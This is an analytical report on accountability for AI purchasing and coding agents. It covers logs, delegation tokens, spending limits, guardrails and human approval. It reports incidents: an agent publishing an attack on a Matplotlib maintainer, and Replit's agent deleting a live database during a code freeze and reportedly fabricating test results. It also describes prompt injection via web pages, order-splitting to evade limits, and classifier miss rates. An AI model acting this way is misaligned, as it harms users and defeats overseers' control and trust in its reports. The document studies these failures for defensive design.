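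In the purchase, the working text shows that a warning existed before the order went out. The retailer's software could have searched for such warnings and stopped. The text doesn't show why the model went ahead anyway. If the unit had never appeared in the text, an investigator still couldn't conclude that it had played no part in the output.

### Who holds the evidence

The retailer's log covers more of the purchase than any other record, but other companies have evidence it lacks. The price tool's provider should have a record of when it switched to boxes and whether anyone proposed telling customers. The model provider may have test results on how often the model acts on unclear quantities. If the model provider returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the retailer can store only that summary.

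All of them have reasons to withhold their records. Entry 5 would show that the retailer set no spending limit, and the tool provider's change history would show that the provider gave no notice. The model provider might cite trade secrets or other customers' privacy, concerns that could be genuine as well as convenient.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that existing records are too coarse to divide responsibility because they were designed for failures of single components. They want evidence of what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm. An agent's log rarely contains this evidence, and a tool provider's knowledge is more likely to appear in its emails and release notes. Hu and colleagues would judge each company by what a reasonably informed company in its role should have anticipated, so that none could benefit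 from poor documentation.

Their broader claim that explicit provenance is the only viable basis for assigning responsibility is too strong. People used contracts, correspondence and witnesses to assign responsibility for business losses long before detailed software logs existed. Those methods would work in the purchasing case too, though they would be slower and might not settle whether the model had received the unit.

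Keeping copies of records in several places makes them harder to withhold. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had begun letting developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools, as a public beta. A retailer that exports traces while its agent runs doesn't have to ask the model provider for them after a dispute starts, but it still has no access to the provider's internal tests. The tool provider has to trust the retailer's copy unless an outsider holds the fingerprints.

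### Privacy, retention and the EU AI Act

A complete log can harm people's privacy, because the model's input might include an employee's emails or a customer's complaint that the retrieval step found. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of its conventions, said that software that captures prompts must let people turn the capture off, partly because users may type in personal information. The agent conventions go further and leave the model's input messages and standing instructions unrecorded unless someone opts in. A retailer that keeps this default would know which model responded in entry 3 but couldn't show that the model's input contained a unit of 12.

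*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* offers one compromise, in which developers can store a SHA-256 fingerprint of the model's input. If the retailer later produces the text from another source, an investigator can check it against the fingerprint. The retailer could also keep the text in a separate store with tighter access and put only its fingerprint into the hash chain. It could then delete someone's personal data without breaking the chain, though it would lose the evidence in the deleted text.

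The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a product. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, states that the recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't require an agent's log to contain plans or parent identifiers, so companies have to work out which fields would serve those purposes.

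Two other articles cover log retention. Under Article 19, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. "Provider" here means the company that puts the system on the market, which is often the platform provider rather than the company that trained the model. Under Article 26(6), as aai-institute summarises it, the deployer must also keep the logs for at least six months. None of these three articles imposes a logging duty on an outside company merely because an agent calls its tool.

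The duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so companies still had no harmonised standard for logging.

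Annex III doesn't list ordinary stock purchasing, so the retailer's agent would probably fall outside these rules even after they take effect. How long the six entries were kept would then depend on the retailer, its contracts and other laws. Copying the Act's six-month period would be risky, because a contract claim can begin years after the order.

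## Agent identity and delegated authority

The retailer's log can show that a sub-agent ordered 500 boxes at 10:02:12. It doesn't prove that anyone had authorised the sub-agent to spend the retailer's money, or identify who is accountable for giving it that authority. That evidence has to be created before the order, when a person gives an agent authority and each time the agent passes some of it on.

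### Identity, permission and the person behind them

Identifying an agent means distinguishing it from other agents, usually by a name or number. Authenticating it means checking that the software using the name is entitled to it. Authorising an act means deciding that the agent may perform it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) define authentication and authorisation in much the same way in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Accountability also requires a record that links the agent to a person or organisation that must answer for it. Sharing a password or key removes the evidence needed for identification, authentication, authorisation and accountability.

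| Question | Evidence in the purchasing example | If everyone shares one key |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The sub-agent's own identifier | The supplier sees only the retailer's account |
| Is it really that agent? | A signature that only the sub-agent can produce | Anyone who has the key passes the check |
| May it place this order? | A signed grant covering the supplier, the product and the amount | The key allows everything the account allows |
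| Who answers for the grant? | The manager who signed it | Any holder of the key could have acted |

Suppose two buyers and three agents log in to the supplier's system with the same password. The supplier knows that one of the five placed the order, but not which one. The retailer may be able to tell from its own log, but only if all five leave records there. If the retailer changes the password to stop one agent, it also locks out the other four users.

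Services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, uses the term "impersonation" for cases where a service can't tell an agent from its user. It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it is acting for the user but remains identifiable as a separate party.

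A company can issue identity documents to its own software automatically, but an outside supplier cannot see the systems that confirm they are valid. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of current standards, found that authentication was the most mature part of the field. The standards handled permission and delegation only in simple cases, and left chains of several agents "completely unaddressed".

### Delegation with signed tokens

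A token is a small digital document that software presents with a request. Its digital signature shows who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, a common method for giving one service limited access to an account at another. It lets a calendar service read a traveller's itinerary from an airline, for example. They combine it with OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. Applied to the retailer, their procedure has four steps:

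1. The purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that verifies people's identities and issues an ID token for the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the same provider. An agent-ID token then describes the agent, and can include its abilities and known limits.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a service can check whether the manager has withdrawn it.
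4. The agent presents its credentials to the supplier's system, which checks the signatures and the limits before accepting an order.

The delegation token also contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach the manager's grant to a different agent. South's white paper describes a more compact form, a single access token with one field for the user and another for the agent acting on the user's behalf. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for whole delegation chains.

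South and colleagues consider standing instructions, such as the manager telling the agent not to overspend, too unreliable to use alone, because a model can misread an instruction or follow a malicious one hidden in its input. They propose that ordinary software enforce precise limits on what the agent can access. A language model could draft those limits from plain English for a person to review.

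The draft may be subtly wrong. For example, a rule that checked only the price per item would allow the order for 500 boxes, whereas a rule on the total would stop it. Neither rule works if the supplier's system ignores it, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party responsible for enforcing the limits can become a critical point of failure.

### The purchase as a delegation chain

Suppose the manager grants the first agent €3,000. The requested goods should cost about €2,000, so the first agent gives the sub-agent less than €3,000.

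| Term | Manager's grant to the first agent | First agent's grant to the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Any stock from this supplier | The requested product only |
| Total spending | €3,000 | €2,200 |
| Number of orders | 10 | 1 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 10:07 |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

The limit of €2,200 leaves some room because 500 items don't fill a whole number of boxes. The nearest sensible order is 42 boxes, which contain 504 items and cost €2,016, so a limit of exactly €2,000 would block it.

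Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, make it a requirement whenever one agent delegates to another. The spending limit at the end of a chain is the smallest limit anywhere along it, which here is

min(€3,000, €2,200) = €2,200.

If the first agent mistakenly wrote €30,000 into the sub-agent's grant, the limit would still be €3,000, as long as the receiving system checked the whole chain and not just the last link.

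The order for 500 boxes costs €24,000, which is above both limits, so the supplier's system refuses it. If that system can't process such tokens, the retailer can send all orders through its own gateway. South's white paper recommends an arrangement that NIST, the US standards agency, describes, in which one component decides whether to allow a request and another intercepts it and enforces the decision. The gateway could then exchange the detailed token for the simple key that an older system requires. The sub-agent must never have access to that key, or it could bypass the gateway.

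The gateway also needs the correct total, so it should use the supplier's own quotation. If it accepts a total calculated by the sub-agent, and the sub-agent has multiplied 500 by €4, the order appears to cost €2,000 and passes. A limit on each order wouldn't be enough, because the sub-agent could place eight orders for 62 boxes and one for 4. Each would cost less than €3,000, but together they would cost €24,000, so both grants limit the total and the number of orders.

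The sub-agent must also be unable to remove its own limits. The first agent can ask a central authorisation server to issue the narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Alternatively, it can add the restriction itself using a format such as Macaroons, which works much like the hash chain that protects a log. Let H be a hash function that also takes a secret key. The issuer of the original token calculates

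s₁ = H(secret key, first grant),

and the first agent adds its restriction by calculating

s₂ = H(s₁, "one order, at most €2,200").

The sub-agent receives the text of the grant and the restriction, together with s₂ but not s₁. The supplier's system has the secret key, so it can recalculate both values and compare the result with s₂. If the sub-agent deletes the restriction, it needs s₁ to make the shorter token valid, and it can't calculate s₁ from s₂. The system that checks a Macaroon must have the secret key, so the supplier would have to issue the original token. A related format, Biscuits, avoids this problem by using public keys.

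None of this helps if the sub-agent inherits the owner's full credentials. If the retailer's account has a credit limit of €50,000, the supplier accepts the order for €24,000 and records only that the retailer placed it. An attacker could do more damage by hiding instructions in a web page that the sub-agent reads. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks software with valid credentials into misusing them.

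Attenuation limits the size of a mistake but does not check whether an order makes sense. If the buyer had wanted only 50 items, the right order would have cost about €200, while a mistaken order for 50 boxes would have cost €2,400. A sub-agent with the manager's full €3,000 would have been authorized to place the mistaken order.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closer to checking the purchase against the request. According to South's white paper, the user's instruction becomes a signed "intent mandate", and approval of a particular purchase becomes a signed "cart mandate". An agent can create the cart mandate itself only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the intent mandate. If those conditions included 500 items and a total of about €2,000, a cart of 500 boxes would need the user's approval. Tomašev and colleagues note that the protocol has no built-in way to recover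 a payment that turns out to be wrong.

### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the sub-agent is about to place a correct order for 42 boxes when the manager learns that the retailer no longer needs the stock. The manager withdraws the first agent's grant at 10:02:10, two seconds before the order. The sub-agent's grant depends on the first agent's grant, so it should end too.

That depends on how the supplier's system checks tokens. If it checks the whole chain with the authorisation server, it detects the withdrawal and refuses the order. If it checks only signatures and expiry times, the tokens still appear valid and the order goes through. The white paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens whose permissions agents narrow without contacting the issuer.

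The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider notify other services that a permission has ended. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which suspicious behaviour by an agent cancels active tokens all along the chain. Both depend on every service receiving the message and acting on it promptly. South's white paper therefore also recommends limiting how many operations a token allows, to keep the possible damage small if revocation comes late. The sub-agent's grant covers one order and expires at 10:07, so late revocation could cost the retailer at most €2,200. Revocation can't undo an order that the supplier has already accepted.

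Cancelling an agent's tokens also leaves its registration in place, so the agent may be able to obtain new tokens later. The white paper recommends deleting the identity of a retired or compromised agent from every connected system. The retailer should still keep a copy of the registration with its logs, because otherwise an investigator might find an identifier that can no longer be traced to anyone.

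### What the Model Context Protocol now requires

The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, originally had no authentication. By June 2025 its authorisation rules used OAuth. That month's revision required an agent's software to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for another server, according to the protocol's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

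The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions, which used to link one request to the next (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to connect two calls now issues an identifier, which the agent returns as an ordinary tool input. An agent's log can therefore show the connection, but the identifier does not prove permission.

The Agentic AI Foundation says the new version also makes the trust relationships between agents' software, servers and authorisation services more explicit. The new version clarifies how software should renew access during long tasks and request extra permissions partway through. When the software requests more, it should keep the permissions it requested earlier. This avoids interruptions, but permissions can accumulate over a long task, although good practice would be to narrow them. A separate extension, which the Model Context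 Protocol blog describes as stable, lets an organisation manage its staff's access to servers centrally.

These rules govern access to a server, but not everything that happens behind it. South's 2025 white paper noted that the protocol had not fully standardised how a server proves its authority to the service it contacts next. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the protocol lacked the rules needed for deep delegation chains and gave callers either full use of a tool or none. Both judgements predate the July version, but the authorisation changes the foundation describes concern trust between services and permissions over time. A retailer that wants its sub-agent's €2,200 limit enforced should plan to build that check into its own gateway.

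### Tokens for duties and prohibitions

The grants in the purchasing example state only what an agent may do, but the loss occurred partly because the agent did not ask the buyer about the unit. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) uses a wider set of tokens from an international standard for specifying business systems. A permit allows an action, an embargo forbids one, and a burden records an obligation on its holder.

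They demonstrate the tokens on a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The matching agent has a permit to assess a patient's eligibility and a burden to explain its assessment. An embargo prevents all AI agents from making the final decision, and a physician holds the burden of making it. The system also links tokens, so that a permit to read a patient's data requires a discharged burden showing that someone has obtained the patient's consent.

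The retailer could likewise make the permit to order depend on a burden to clear up any doubt about units, which the first agent would hold until the buyer replied. If the first agent transferred the burden to the sub-agent, the log would record the transfer, so the duty couldn't be lost in the handover. Milosevic and Rabhi stress that agents can pass on obligations in this way while legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations the agents act for.

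They also argue that designers can prove such properties from the specification and have software monitor them while the system runs. For the retailer, a proof could establish that no order goes out while a burden remains open, but not that the software creates a burden whenever a unit is unclear. That still depends on the model or some other check detecting the problem.

### Answering for a subcontractor

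Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C. A has no agreement with C and may not know that C exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose making B answerable to A for the whole task, including C's part. If C's mistake causes a loss, A claims compensation from B under their agreement, and B claims it from C under a separate one. B also checks C's work and sends A signed evidence of the result.

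The person at the start of a long delegation chain can't realistically inspect every agent in it, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

An agent cannot pay compensation, so a company has to guarantee each of these promises. In the purchase, the retailer runs both agents, so a claim that followed the chain would be the retailer's claim against itself. The scheme would achieve more if another company ran the sub-agent, because that company would be responsible for the 500 boxes even if it blamed a subcontractor. A rule that made the sub-agent stop would help in both cases, because the manager would see that the order was for €24,000 and the grant was for €2,200.

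The price tool's provider isn't part of the delegation chain, because nobody gave it authority to buy anything. A complete record of delegation would show how the sub-agent got authority to spend, but not the change from single items to boxes.

A token can also name someone who had little real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where people sit in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. If the retailer required its manager to sign hundreds of grants a day, each signature would identify the manager without showing that the manager had considered the decision. An investigator would then want to know who at the retailer had designed the process.

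### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the purchasing example, the supplier is willing to deal with the agent. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the user gives permission but the website refuses. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon for its user. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. A lower court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the agent from making purchases on Amazon.

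On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court considered Amazon unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court as saying that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

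Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The ruling did not end the underlying lawsuit, which was still under way in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

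A delegation token could have proved that a customer had asked Comet to buy something, but it would not have resolved this dispute, because Amazon could still have refused to accept it. With OAuth, such a refusal keeps the agent out, because the agent needs a token that the service recognises. A browser agent doesn't need a token, since it clicks through the same pages as a person. South's white paper warns that such agents bypass the usual access controls and that websites can hardly tell them from their users.

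One proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, would have agent companies sign their software's web requests. Websites could then admit agents they trust while blocking anonymous bots. But they could also use the signatures to block a particular company, so a company in Perplexity's position has little reason to sign if it expects to be blocked.

Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents, which is a very broad reading of a preliminary ruling about hacking laws. The ruling also does not settle who is responsible if Comet buys the wrong product. A court can treat the user as the one who visits a website without holding the user responsible for every mistake in the software's design.

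### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes the change as a minor performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. According to his first post, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the project required any new code to involve a person who understood the change. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice, and nobody knew who was behind the account.

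The operator later came forward, but only anonymously. A follow-up on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog, set out the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts, so it wasn't using a person's identity. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack. When the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

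The account name identified the agent, and GitHub's login tied its activity to whoever controlled the account. The operator had given the agent the means to publish, while Matplotlib had refused to accept code without a responsible person. But the account was not linked to anyone who could be held accountable. South's white paper criticises a similar gap in systems that let any software register itself without a link to a real developer or organisation, because they leave no paper trail.

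It remains unclear how much the agent did by itself. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and argued that people were overhyping such agents. A signed delegation token couldn't settle the question, because it would show what the operator had permitted but not what the operator typed. Only the agent's full logs could show that, and Shambaugh had only the record of its public activity on GitHub.

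With a token, Shambaugh would at least have had someone to question. GitHub could require a token from every declared agent and let an identity provider keep the operator's name private unless a dispute arose. This would protect people who have good reasons to contribute under a pseudonym. However, the provider could see where each agent went, and South and colleagues warn that this could allow extensive profiling of users. The rule would also miss operators who gave an agent an ordinary human account and never declared it.

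## Limits on actions and human approval

A €2,200 limit in a sub-agent's grant has no effect unless software refuses orders above it. Lu and colleagues call such software a guardrail and place it between the model and everything it exchanges data with. An approval checkpoint makes the agent wait until a person agrees, so its value depends on what that person sees and how carefully they read it.

### Guardrails and the people who set them

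Guardrails can stand at five positions in the CSIRO architecture.

| Position | What the guardrail can do | In the failed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Refuse or change a request, for example by removing personal data | Nothing to catch, because the buyer clearly asked for 500 items at €4 |
| Retrieved data | Refuse or change what the agent fetches from memory or documents | Mark an old note about the supplier as out of date |
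| Model output | Change the model's text or hold it back | Hold back a quantity of 500 when the same text marks the unit as unclear |
| Tool call | Check what goes to a tool and what comes back | Detect that the unit has changed from 1 to 12, or refuse an order above €2,500 |
| Intermediate step | Decide whether the next step should happen, or substitute a fixed response | Put a question to the buyer before the sub-agent starts |

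A check on the model's output, the tool call or the intermediate step could have stopped the order for 500 boxes, but different companies were best placed to write each check. The retailer knows its budget, so it should set the spending limit. It is less likely to write a rule about changed units, because it would have to foresee that the price tool's provider might switch to boxes. A platform provider with many customers who use agents for purchasing has more reason to expect such changes and could include the check by default. Whoever writes a rule should answer for its content. The owner should also answer for keeping a bad default if the product lets the owner see and change it.

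Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a product that divides the rules in this way. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier model reviews its risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which covers how to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it. Customers can edit the lists of what to trust, block and exempt. A customer that lists an outside server as trusted has to explain that setting if the agent leaks data to the server, and Anthropic has to explain the fixed instructions if they lead the classifier to misread what a user authorised.

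Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, though the sample is small and the true rate could be quite different. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

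Sub-agents make permission harder to judge. Inside a sub-agent, the first agent's brief replaces the user's message, so any task in it appears fully authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the brief before the sub-agent starts. In the purchase, a guardrail could not compare the brief with the buyer's own words after that point. However, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tools' replies so that an attacker can't use them to influence the classifier, which means it would not receive the reply with a unit of 12. The retailer would still need a separate check on units or spending.

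### Risk assessment and plan review

A guardrail usually checks one step, while the continuous risk assessor tracks measures of risk throughout a run. For the retailer, a useful measure would be the ratio of committed spending to expected spending, which reached 12 in the failed purchase. A warning at a ratio of 1.5 would catch that order and a series of small orders that added up to the same amount. Somebody has to choose the measure and the threshold. If the retailer set the threshold at 15, the assessor would work as designed but miss the order, and the retailer would be responsible for the bad rule. The retailer would also have to explain itself if a warning was sent to an inbox nobody read.

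Plan reflection means reviewing and revising a plan before the agent carries it out. In self-reflection, the agent reviews its own plan. This takes few resources, but a model that has already gone ahead despite an unclear unit may well approve the same plan again. The platform provider or the owner writes the instructions for this review, and whoever wrote them is responsible if they don't mention units. In cross-reflection, another agent or model reviews the plan. A reviewer from another company may make different mistakes, but the owner still chooses the reviewer and what it receives, so the owner is at fault if the reviewer sees the quantity but not the tool's reply.

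In human reflection, a person reviews the agent's plan. Liu and colleagues list contestability as one of its benefits, because the person can object before anything happens. At 10:02:03 the plan was to check the price and order 500 items, and the buyer would have had no reason to object. The problem appeared only when the price tool replied a few seconds later, so the useful time to review the plan was between the price check and the order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 48 participants preferred confirmation at intermediate points to a single confirmation at the end.

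Some evidence also suggests that people read plans more critically than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Part of the gap must exist because most individual actions are harmless. Users may also reject a plan because of its style or cost rather than because it is dangerous.

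### What the approver sees

A limit of €2,500 per order would allow the correct order for 42 boxes and block the one for 500. The retailer could instead require the agent to get the buyer's approval before placing any order above €2,500. This would allow occasional large purchases, but the mistaken order would also go through if the buyer clicked "yes".

Neither version catches a mistaken €2,400 order for 50 boxes. An approval threshold of €200 would, but if 30 of the agent's 40 daily orders exceed €200 and two exceed €2,500, the buyer would have to answer 30 requests a day instead of two.

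The wording of the request matters at least as much as the threshold. Compare two requests for the same order:

- Approve order: 500 units?
- Approve order: 6,000 items, €24,000? You asked for 500 items, about €2,000.

The first request fits both the order the buyer wanted and the order the agent is about to place, because "units" could mean items or boxes, so a "yes" doesn't show which order the buyer agreed to. The second request describes only the order the agent is about to place. If the buyer approves it after reading it, the retailer has good evidence that the buyer consented to 6,000 items. As with the gateway's spending check, both figures should come from the supplier's quotation, not from the model.

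Existing products often ask users to approve a command without showing its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. In 31 of them, this kind of approval request was a contributing cause. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval request displayed a dense script with several commands instead of the file's name and the old and new words. Short commands can be just as uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup program doesn't show what the program contains. The reports come mostly from people with complaints, so they show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

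Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that approval requests make an action's consequences clearer, including whether the action is reversible. For the retailer, that would mean telling the buyer whether the supplier accepts returns.

### Whether approval transfers responsibility

A company that sells or runs an agent might argue that the person who approved an action is responsible for it. The argument needs several premises:

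1. The approver understood what the agent was about to do.
2. The approver had enough time to consider it.
3. The approver could refuse.
4. Anyone who agrees to an action under these conditions becomes responsible for it, and the other parties cease to be.

A buyer who sees only "500 units" doesn't understand the order, so the first premise fails. The second fails if the buyer has to answer hundreds of requests during a shift. The third fails if the buyer can click "no" but has little real freedom to refuse, because refusing one order cancels the whole day's purchasing or because managers penalise buyers for delays. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a single action without ruling out the agent's whole approach, which would make it easier to refuse.

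The fourth premise is wrong even when the other three hold, because approval makes the approver answerable for the order without releasing anyone else. A buyer who reads "6,000 items, €24,000", has plenty of time and approves the order anyway must explain that decision. But the price tool's provider is still responsible for changing its units without notice, and the retailer is still responsible for choosing to rely on one person's attention.

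When people forget this, the approver can end up in the moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. The term comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The human operator takes the blame, which protects the automated system and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control-room light indicated that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators could see the command but not its effect, much like a buyer who approves "500 units".

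Elish's idea excuses approvers only to the extent that they lacked the information, time or power to change the outcome. A buyer who ignored a clear warning about €24,000 had all three.

People tend to follow an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, makes it harder to tell whether an approver used their own judgement. Experience doesn't reliably prevent it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

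In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed a dataset with Claude Code. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

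Because both options were defensible, the trial doesn't show that the specialists accepted mistakes. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, the effect is large, and it casts doubt on a common form of evidence. A buyer who says "I checked the order and it looked right" may believe it but be repeating a reason the agent supplied.

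### How people respond to approval requests

The largest body of data on real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

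That reading is plausible, but watching works only if there is time to step in or a way to undo the action. In the purchase, the order came 12 seconds after the buyer's request.

The same study analysed 998,481 individual tool calls from Anthropic's other customers. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change, so the 0.8 per cent may not apply to purchasing.

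It takes an experiment to tell whether an approval was a mistake, because usage data can't show this. Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

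The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. The developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

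Human approval worked better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, a second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The people who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study.

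The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. But Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, and they read plain descriptions that included the amounts. That is much more like reading "6,000 items, €24,000" than reading a line of code in the middle of a long session.

In Yan's study, the group that wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they usually agreed. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. In a typical case, 19 of 31 people in this group approved the lounge pass when asked, compared with 11 of 34 in the group that decided everything.

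Yan recruited some later participants only for the rule-writing group, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. Participants in every group said they felt very much in control, including those who had let most of the unrequested actions through. Writing the rule and then approving the action was associated with weaker protection in this experiment, although a record of both would look like strong evidence that the user was responsible.

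Replacing the human approver with a classifier also changes who is accountable. With manual approval, a company can cite the user's decision to allow an action, whereas in auto mode the company's own software approves it under rules the company mostly wrote. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible as long as they have few enough requests to read them properly.

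### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin was using the agent in a 12-day experiment and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page.

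Lemkin had asked for both a limit and an approval checkpoint, but they existed only as instructions to a model. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze or made the agent wait for his answer. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in 56 of their 290 reports, in which a model failed to follow a user's explicit instructions. Sometimes the model ignored an instruction that was still in its input, and sometimes the software had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session.

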